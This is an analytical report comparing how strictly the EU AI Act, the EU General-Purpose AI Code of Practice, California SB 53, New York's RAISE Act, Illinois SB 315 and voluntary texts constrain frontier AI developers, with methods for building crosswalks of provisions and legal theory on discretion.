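# Comparing how strict AI safety codes, laws and standards are

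## The documents being compared and what "stringency" means

Governments, companies and standards bodies have all written safety rules for the most capable AI models, and the rules overlap. A company that trains such a model in California and sells access to it in New York and Paris may have to produce a written safety policy, risk assessments and incident reports under several texts at once. The stringency of a text is how tightly it constrains the company. Stringency is hard to compare because two texts can name the same duty but leave very different amounts to the company's judgment.

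EU law uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a model and owes the duties, while the US laws use "developer" for much the same role. The unit of comparison is the provision, meaning one separable duty, permission or exemption in a text.

### The documents

The EU's AI Act, a binding 2024 regulation, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers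 of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The four duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers more detail on what to do. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code, for short), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. The chapter has ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out. The Commission released the full Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, as the Georgetown research centre CSET reported, and confirmed it as an official compliance tool on 1 August, according to MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025).

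Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and lists xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and keeps a side-by-side summary of the EU and state rules. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the four duties and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. For providers that do sign, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

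California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developers. Every "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

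New York and Illinois soon followed California with similar laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats most of California's definitions word for word, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three statutes share a core template, to which Illinois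 adds a yearly independent audit. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 1 January 2028.

The remaining texts are not legally binding. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's 2026 comparison of nine frameworks, counts 20 signatories. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI work but does not set a level of safety for the product. ISO 31000 gives guidance on risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management for AI. The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

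| Document | Author | Legal status | Who is covered | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU legislature | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Duties from 2 Aug 2025; enforcement from 2 Aug 2026 |
| EU Code | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the Act | Signatories that provide such models | Released 10 July 2025; confirmed 1 Aug 2025 |
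| California SB 53 | State legislature | Binding | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duties only above $500m revenue | Enacted 29 Sept 2025; in effect 1 Jan 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | Binding | Same thresholds; models with a link to New York | Signed 19 Dec 2025; amended 27 Mar 2026; in effect 1 Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Binding | Same thresholds | Signed July 2026; in effect 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit duties 1 Jan 2028 |
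| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | Voluntary | Signatory companies | May 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary standard, open to certification | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | 2023 |
| ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO; ISO and IEC | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation | 2018; 2023 |
| White House accord | Trump administration and companies | Voluntary | Signatory companies | 29 Sept 2026 |

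### Training compute and the two thresholds

All four statutes identify the models they cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule of thumb estimates this total as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or word fragment) of training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25, operations, which is the EU's threshold. The three states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, a number that CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CSIS also describes the unit as operations "per second", which is a mistake, because the thresholds measure total operations regardless of how fast the computers run.

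The EU threshold is less rigid than the American one. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself.

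SB 53 has no such flexibility. It treats every model above 10^26 operations as a frontier model and excludes every model below that, regardless of how dangerous the model is. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions by regulation.

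CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found, as of May 2026, three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's presumption, with a threshold ten times lower than SB 53's, therefore reached about six times as many models. But the estimates are a weak basis for identifying which companies are covered. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, while METR also names Google and Anthropic among the developers that these laws govern. Part of this disagreement may come from the statute's wording, since a company becomes a frontier developer once it has *started* training with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, before outsiders have any model to estimate. California's legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty and told the Department of Technology to consider whether anyone other than the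 developer can verify who is covered.

### Systemic risk, catastrophic risk and safety frameworks

The EU and the states also differ over which harms count. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. METR lists four risks that signatories of the EU Code must assess and mitigate: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and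 new transparency requirements* (2026) added threats to fundamental rights to that list.

"Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is much narrower. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of the kinds just listed, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Information that was already public in similar form does not count. New York and Illinois use the same definition, and New York adds that a fall in share value is not property damage.

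Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk must meet the harm threshold and arise through one of the three routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on SB 53 and its later comparison, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, both list the threshold and the routes as four alternatives. That would make any expert-level help with a weapon a catastrophic risk, even if it could hurt only a handful of people, and the state laws would look much broader than they are. Requiring both the threshold and a route leaves large gaps between the regimes. A model that covertly sways millions of voters could pose a systemic risk in the EU but no catastrophic risk in California. The same is true of an autonomous cyberattack that shuts down a port at a cost of $300 million and injures nobody.

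Nearly all the texts call for a safety framework, which is a provider's own written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds the company uses, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). The EU Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. In California, a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. The company therefore writes much of the rule that binds it, so a comparison that records only whether a framework is required will miss most of what matters.

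### Four components of stringency

Stringency is how much a text constrains a provider. It is best treated as four separate things, because a single word like "strict" does not distinguish them.

A text's scope is the range of companies, models, risks and stages of a model's life that it covers. California requires a company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations to produce a transparency report, but not a safety framework. If the company puts the same model on the EU market, it will normally have to meet all four duties of Article 55.

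Demand is how much work or restraint a duty, as written, requires. SB 53 requires a provider to list the languages its new model supports, which takes minutes. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, which takes a skilled team and a lot of computing time.

The documents also differ in provider discretion, the range of conduct a provider may choose from and still comply. California and New York both require a large provider to report on internal-use risks every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". The provider specifies that schedule in California, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.

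Force covers whether a text is binding, who can enforce it, how anyone checks compliance and what happens after a breach. For example, a provider can be fined in California for ignoring its published framework, while ignoring its Seoul commitments leads to bad press rather than a fine.

Demand and discretion are the hardest two components to separate. A duty to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities sounds demanding, but a provider that picks its own thresholds can set them too high for any of its models to reach. Judging demand at face value first shows how much this discretion weakens the duty, which a single overall impression would hide. This is a practical reason for separating the two, and one could still object that such a duty was never demanding, so the two components are really one.

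A text can be strict on one component of stringency and lax on another. The AI Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models, for which the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as an indicative threshold. That tier covers far more models than any state law but requires little beyond documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. California's SB 1047 would have required much more, including audits and the capacity to shut a model down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so its requirements never took effect.

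CSIS places the Seoul commitments among the lightest-touch frameworks it compared, which is surely right about their legal force. But on one point they demand more than the statutes do. They include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, and CSIS observes that legislators have not agreed on any such requirement. Its example is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to restrict access to its Mythos model, which was consistent with the pledge but which no authority could have compelled.

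RAISE can fairly be called weaker overall after its amendments, but some of its requirements grew. As the New York legislature first passed it, the bill barred the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that bar and cut the penalties, but added requirements for a transparency report and a disclosure statement. They also replaced a test based on compute spending with one based on revenue.

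### Who needs the comparison

Members of the US Congress have an immediate use for a comparison of stringency. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft includes the core elements of the state laws and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Anyone voting on it needs to know whether it would constrain providers as much as the state laws it displaced, which can't be determined just by checking that both cover the same topics.

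State officials face the same problem, and for them making the comparison is a legal duty or close to one. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the office must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true. RAISE has the same clause. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed act, goes further. Under it, compliance with a designated federal regime can replace compliance with the entire state act, provided that the regime is equivalent on risk mitigation and equivalent or stricter on reporting and audits. None of these clauses gives a method for judging "stricter". A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety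 Act* (2026), would not require that judgment. As introduced, it treats a developer as having met its publication duties if the developer agrees to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

Companies need to know whether one set of documents can satisfy every regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is an attempt at such a document, written as if by an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company can't simply follow the strictest law, because no single text is strictest on every point. The EU covers more risks, Illinois requires a yearly audit, and New York gives its officials a say in decisions that California leaves to the company.

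Comparisons can also inform the choice of which kind of text to use as a template for later rules. Appointed experts wrote the EU Code to a deadline, while committees of national delegations write ISO standards by consensus, with industry well represented. Under the AI Act, providers may rely on the Code only until a European harmonised standard is published. Complying with that standard will then give them a presumption of conformity, which complying with the Code does not. If the standards leave providers more leeway than the Code does, this change will loosen the European regime without any amendment to the Act. California gives standards a smaller role by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards.

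## Choosing versions, splitting texts into provisions and lining them up

To begin a comparison, the analyst fixes a date for the versions being compared, decides what counts as one duty, puts matching duties in the same row of a table and notes where a text has no match. These seemingly clerical choices can determine which text comes out stricter, and careful organisations have made mistakes with them.

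### The cut-off date and the version

AI safety rules change quickly, and a bill can keep its name while its contents change, so a comparison has to state its cutoff date and which version of each text it used. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) did both in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They searched for rules up to 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They checked every document against its official text, did not accept summaries or news reports as sources, and deposited versioned snapshots of their data.

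The safest way to identify a US state statute is by the number the state gives to the final text. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a bill-tracker page, lists SB 53 as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025. The Illinois act is Public Act 104-0538. Bill numbers are less reliable. Davis Wright Tremaine cites the amended RAISE Act as S.8828, while a Future of Privacy Forum chart cites it as A 9449. An earlier Forum chart lists the original bill as A 6953 but links to the page for A6453.

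Those two charts also show how far a law can move under one name. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, made the first in autumn 2025, when the New York legislature had passed RAISE but the governor had not signed it. Gluck redid the chart to take in the governor's amendments. Several rows changed completely:

| Point compared | RAISE in the first chart | RAISE in the second chart |
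|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage | Same definition as SB 53, with a threshold of 50 people |
| Smaller models trained from a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Row removed |
| Public transparency report | None | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
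| Regulators' power to make rules | California's described as broader | New York's described as direct, California's as advisory |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's amended law does not ban dangerous deployments, and its definition of risk is no narrower than California's, but a reader with only the first chart would think otherwise on both points. The second chart wrongly treats the amendments as part of the December 2025 signing. Governor Hochul did not sign the amended text until March 2026.

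An updated chart can also contain outdated commentary. The comparison column of the second chart still includes the claim that RAISE requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk before an incident is reportable. That phrase comes from the original bill's definition of a safety incident. The same chart describes the new definition as identical to California's, which doesn't contain the phrase. Anyone revising a comparison therefore has to reread the commentary as well as the quoted provisions.

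Drafts are still worth including when the purpose is to see what legislators considered and rejected, as long as the table labels them as drafts. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have started the yearly audits in January 2027 and required the auditor to report any noncompliance it identified. The act that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July, as Dougherty reported, starts them in 2028 and requires a description of "material deviations". It also sets stricter requirements for auditors, who can have no financial interest in the company and must show that they are competent in the safety of frontier models. An analyst using the May text would therefore overestimate how strict the act is on timing and reporting, and underestimate how strict it is about who can be an auditor.

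The EU Code has gone through the same process. The European Commission published the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which its drafters described as the basis for a final drafting round. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared that draft in detail with what AI companies already do. Their report came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission released the final Code. The final Code's safety and security chapter has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the draft. Stelling and colleagues stated which version they had used, but CSIS later cited their findings as a comparison with the Code without mentioning that it was a draft. The findings may well still apply, since much of the substance could have survived under new numbering, but checking this would require matching the measures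 again.

### Whole documents, topics or provisions

The next choice is the unit of comparison. Comparing whole documents is quick and suits questions that have one answer per document, such as whether it is legally binding or when it takes effect, but it is a poor way to compare duties. Schwab and colleagues point out, for example, that public trackers that list a country's AI laws and their status do not usually show which duties those laws impose or on whom.

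Sorting provisions by topic, as CSIS did for nine frameworks, gives a table that a legislator can read in ten minutes. The nine are six state bills (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, California's vetoed SB 1047, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts), the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that the AI company Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS found that all nine call for a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all also call for security measures, and most protect whistleblowers. CSIS concludes that the frameworks converge on how to govern a model but differ over which businesses, models and risks to regulate and how large a harm has to be to count.

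This result is useful, but the agreement comes partly from the method. The broader a topic is, the more likely every text is to cover it. "Risk mitigation", for example, can cover both a duty to reduce a risk to an acceptable level and a duty to describe how one reduces risks. The nine frameworks are also not independent of one another. CSIS itself explains their similarity by "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and civil society groups took part in several drafting processes and state legislators borrowed from one another.

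Comparing laws by topic can also obscure who owes each duty. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers have at least $500 million in revenue, which omits the law's lower tier for developers with less revenue. A table with a row for each duty would have shown the two tiers separately.

Comparing provision by provision avoids this and is the best way to judge stringency, but it is slow and needs a rule for where one provision ends and the next begins. Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a document, with some exceptions, such as sections containing checks that happen at different times. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, setting prohibitions and monitoring breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They concluded that the jurisdictions' provisions are similar in form but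 differ in legal force. Across 101 documents, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required companies to evaluate the models they develop.

The 22 percent doesn't seem to depend much on how legislators divide their texts into sections, since counting whole documents gives a similar share (20 of the 101 are binding). The figure describes only the study's twenty jurisdictions, which Schwab and colleagues chose deliberately rather than at random. They left out US law and most voluntary company commitments.

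Raw counts are a much less safe measure of strictness, and Schwab and colleagues warn that theirs show where rules are dense, not where they are strong. Section 10 of the Illinois act, for example, contains the safety framework, its yearly review, the transparency report, the audit, the reports on internal use, a ban on misleading statements and a permission to redact. An analyst who makes one record per section could count all of this as a single provision. Another could split the framework duty alone into forty, because the company must write, implement, comply with and publish a document on ten topics. A practical test for splitting a duty is whether a company could meet one part while breaching another. A company can publish a framework and then ignore it, so publishing and complying should be separate entries. The two can still share a row heading, but analysts should not add them up.

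### Building the crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that sets matching provisions of several texts side by side. The usual shortcut for choosing the rows is to take them from one of the texts. Stelling and colleagues used the measures in the draft Code as their rows. They searched the published safety frameworks, model documentation and other papers of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

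That is good evidence that many of the draft's measures had some precedent in the industry, which was still in question while companies were deciding whether to sign. It is weaker evidence that company practices matched the draft. Five out of more than a dozen companies is fewer than half. A passage can be relevant to a measure without promising as much as the measure requires, and Stelling and colleagues say that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance. The rows also came from the Code, so the comparison left out any company practice with no counterpart there.

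A comparison table tends to favour the text its rows come from. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, one of the laws they assess. They accept that the EU ranks as the most complete regime partly for this reason and partly because of what the law contains. They tried to reduce the effect by setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does. Another remedy is to build the table twice, once from each text, and keep the provisions that don't match well. Harmful manipulation in the EU Code, for example, has no counterpart in SB 53, while theft or extortion by a model acting on its own, which SB 53 covers, fits the Code's four named risks only loosely.

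METR uses SB 53 as the base for the state laws and compares the EU Code with it topic by topic, noting where Illinois goes further. It doesn't discuss RAISE separately because RAISE is similar to SB 53. Nearly every statement has a footnote to the section that supports it. Using one law as the base keeps the summary short but can leave out small differences between the state laws, including ones that matter for discretion, such as New York's say over how often a company reports on internal use.

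Deciding whether two provisions match is harder than choosing the rows. CSIS groups the Illinois audit with the Code's requirement for outside evaluators as examples of mandatory third-party evaluation. METR puts them under separate headings, which is better because the Code's evaluators test the model, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework. The act doesn't direct the auditor to judge whether the model is safe, so a company with a dangerous model and poor precautions could pass the audit if it described those precautions honestly.

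Publication is another doubtful match. CSIS counts publishing the safety framework among the four measures common to all nine texts. According to METR, the Code requires a signatory to give its framework to the EU's AI Office, but to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. California requires publication in every case, subject to redactions. So California requires more public disclosure, even though the Code's framework probably takes more work to write.

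Each cell of a crosswalk should quote the provision, give its section number, and show who owes the duty, who receives the result, when the duty applies and which words qualify it. Compilers can add a tick afterwards for readers in a hurry. Schwab and colleagues recorded the exact text of every provision, in the original language and in English, so others can challenge a match without repeating the whole search.

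### Recording what is missing

An empty cell can mean that the text has no such provision, that another law covers the point, or that the analyst did not look. To separate the first case from the last, Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had checked a fixed list of official sources and an outside expert had reviewed the findings without identifying a further document. Where they could not complete the search, they wrote "coverage uncertain". They recorded South Africa as a confirmed absence in all four areas, after its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026. A reader could otherwise have taken the blank row for unfinished work.

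Even a confirmed finding that a provision is absent applies only to the provision as the analyst defined it. Schwab and colleagues counted reporting duties only if actual serious harm triggers them, so a country that requires companies to report only near misses would be coded the same as a country with no reporting duty. They disclose this. Reports of near misses may be more valuable than reports of disasters, so a crosswalk of safety codes should carry similar notes.

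The analyst should also check whether other laws cover the same subject. For example, the EU Code gives only brief examples of good practice on whistleblower protection, so a comparison confined to the Code would rank it well below SB 53. But a separate EU directive already protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, as both CSIS and METR note, and the cell for the Code should point to that directive. Similarly, the finding by CSIS and Gluck that RAISE has no whistleblower protections applies only to RAISE, not to New York employment law as a whole.

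It also helps to record provisions that a legislature removed from a bill. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. The removal doesn't change what a provider must do today, but it would make it hard to argue later that SB 53 implies a similar duty.

### One row in full: the security of model weights

Nearly every text has something on protecting model weights from theft. CSIS found security measures in all of its nine frameworks except Anthropic's proposal, so a table of ticks would show almost complete agreement. With the wording filled in, the row looks different:

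| Text | What the provider must do | Threats mentioned | What it must protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | None specified | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU Code | Set a security goal and implement measures adequate to meet it | At least outside attackers not working for a state, and insiders, including a model that copies itself out | The signatory's models with systemic risk |
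| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches its cybersecurity practices | "Internal or external parties" | Unreleased model weights |
| RAISE, as first passed | Describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk if implemented | Unauthorised access and misuse | Frontier models |
| RAISE, as amended | Publish and follow a framework describing how it handles its cybersecurity practices | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
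| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53, from 2028, with a yearly audit | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

The EU Code sets a minimum standard for security. A signatory must decide which attackers it will keep out, including at least its own staff, criminals and other non-state outsiders, and put in place security good enough to do so. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover security but doesn't set a minimum standard. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists this as the seventh of the framework's ten topics, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". A company whose practices would stop a careless employee but not a competent criminal gang could comply with this part of SB 53 by describing them accurately and following them, but it would be in breach of the Code.

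This difference seems deliberate. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state the aim of creating "more transparency" and say that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A legislature with that aim would want companies to disclose their security measures rather than meet a set level of security.

Under SB 53, however, a company must keep to the practices it publishes, and METR notes that each violation can cost up to $1 million. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare what different providers promise. The Code's minimum leaves out attackers who work for a government, arguably the most capable thieves a frontier developer faces, though a signatory may choose a higher goal. The row supports the judgement that the Code demands more than SB 53 on weight security, but not that either text would keep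 weights safe from a foreign intelligence service.

RAISE began between the two. The original bill required a description, as California does, but the protections described had to be reasonable and capable of reducing the risk appropriately. Those words appear in Gluck's first chart. The amendments replaced them with California's list of topics, a change that would not show up in a table that only ticks whether each version has a provision.

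Even a good summary can omit a word that limits a duty. METR describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain how they protect "frontier model weights", leaving out "unreleased". This makes no difference for a company that keeps all its weights secret, but a company that publishes the weights of some models would appear to have a duty that the statute doesn't impose. Gluck's charts make a similar mistake in shortening the definition of catastrophic risk. They refer to conduct that would be "a crime" if a human committed it, but the law lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

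### When published tables disagree

CSIS and METR disagree on how quickly Illinois's SB 315 requires a company to report a critical safety incident. CSIS groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the Massachusetts bill and gives the usual deadline as 15 days, while METR gives 72 hours. A third summary wouldn't settle the matter, since its writer might have relied on CSIS or METR.

Under section 15(c) of the act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute shows that METR is right, and METR's footnote to section 15(c) makes the claim easy to check.

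It is unclear where CSIS's figure of 15 days came from. CSIS may have confused the bill with another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which sets deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, or assumed that Illinois copied California on this point as it did on many others. The figure probably did not come from an earlier draft of the same bill, because the amendment of 11 May already had the 72-hour deadline. CSIS's text does contain traces of an older version, however. One passage still discusses Illinois H.B. 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which is not among CSIS's nine frameworks. That bill set no deadline and left each developer to state when it would report.

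The error affects CSIS's broader conclusion that companies have longer to report incidents in the EU than under most of the US bills. The deadlines CSIS lists for the EU Code range from two to 15 days, no longer than the 15 days it lists for California, Illinois and Massachusetts. With the Illinois figure corrected, two of the three enacted state laws have an ordinary deadline of three days. The Code allows longer than that for everything except serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The conclusion is therefore roughly right for the enacted laws, but it doesn't follow from the figures CSIS gives.

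Other slips are easier to catch. CSIS says SB 53 applies from January 2027, which is a year late. Gluck's first chart describes California's threshold of 50 deaths as "higher" than New York's 100, but a lower threshold brings more risks under the law. Mistakes like these are normal in tables with hundreds of cells, and they don't make the comparisons worthless. But anyone basing a decision on a particular cell should check the statute first. For a full crosswalk, a second person should check at least every number, date and threshold against the official text, because other writers copy those entries.

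People can read the same statutes and still disagree about what they require. METR says that New York's RAISE Act requires a more detailed safety framework than California's SB 53 does, while Gluck's second chart describes the two requirements as largely identical. Gluck does note that a company must describe how it "approaches" each topic in California and how it "handles" each topic in New York, and thinks this may modestly suggest that New York expects more in practice. Checking the quotations can't resolve the disagreement, because it depends on how much the change of wording narrows what a company may do.

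## How law and political science measure discretion

Legal scholars and political scientists were studying how much freedom a legal text leaves long before anyone wrote rules for frontier AI. Some developed concepts to describe that freedom, and others tried to quantify it. Most of the quantitative measures, however, cover the freedom a legislature gives to government agencies. Comparing AI safety rules requires measuring the freedom left to companies, and a law can increase one while reducing the other.

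### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) sorted legal commands by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a court or regulator decides the content afterwards, when judging what someone did. Rules take more work to write, because the legislature has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict the court's answer, and the court then has to reach one. Rules therefore usually save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

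By this reasoning, legislators have some justification for using standards in AI law. Few companies train frontier models, and their methods change so quickly that a detailed rule could be out of date before it had justified the effort of writing it. The texts contain both rules and standards. Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is mostly a rule, while the AI Act's requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is a standard.

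*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be a single number, and a standard can list twelve factors for the court to weigh, so counting details won't show whether a provision is a rule or a standard.

A standard also gives a company less freedom than its vague wording suggests. A provider that must keep its security "adequate" first decides what that means, but an authority can later rule that it chose wrongly. If the text instead requires whatever the provider "considers appropriate", the provider's own choice is much closer to final. An analyst should therefore ask who decides what a vague word means, and when. A cautious company facing a vague standard and an active regulator may do more than a precise rule would have required. Until authorities have decided some cases, neither the company nor the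 analyst can know how strict the standard is.

### Plans that companies write themselves

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed laws that require companies to study their own risks and write their own plans for controlling them. They contrasted this approach with two more familiar ones. Technology-based regulation requires specific measures, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. One of their examples of management-based regulation was food safety, where US rules required processors to find the points in production where a hazard could arise and set up controls there.

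Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach was most useful where companies differ a lot and the government can't easily measure results. Results are hard to measure in frontier AI because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company's precautions were good, whereas an inspector can sample a chimney's emissions. This helps explain why nearly all the AI texts ask for a safety framework.

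When a law requires companies to write their own plans, the freedom it leaves them depends on whether they must follow the plan and whether anyone else has a say in its contents. Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. SB 53 is stricter in this respect because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. A law can go further by setting a minimum for the plan's contents, as the EU Code does for security, or by letting a regulator reject a weak plan. These differences matter more than whether the text calls the document a "framework", "plan" or "protocol".

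The approach also assumes that companies understand their own risks. In the Microsoft-funded study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined UK regulation of online platforms and financial services, data protection law, and the EU AI Act. They found that all four regimes govern technology in a similar way, by having the organisation identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and correct them.

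Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents make this harder, because the organisation has to foresee what a system will do when it chooses its own means to a goal. Knowledge is also spread along the supply chain. A developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, and the customers may not know those limitations. If this is right, discretion would be a problem even without bad faith, because a conscientious provider could still write an inadequate plan. A text that gives companies less discretion would need someone else who knows more.

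### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), proposed three scales for comparing international agreements:

- Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its parties.
- Precision is how clearly it defines what they must, may or must not do.
- Delegation is how much authority it gives to third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

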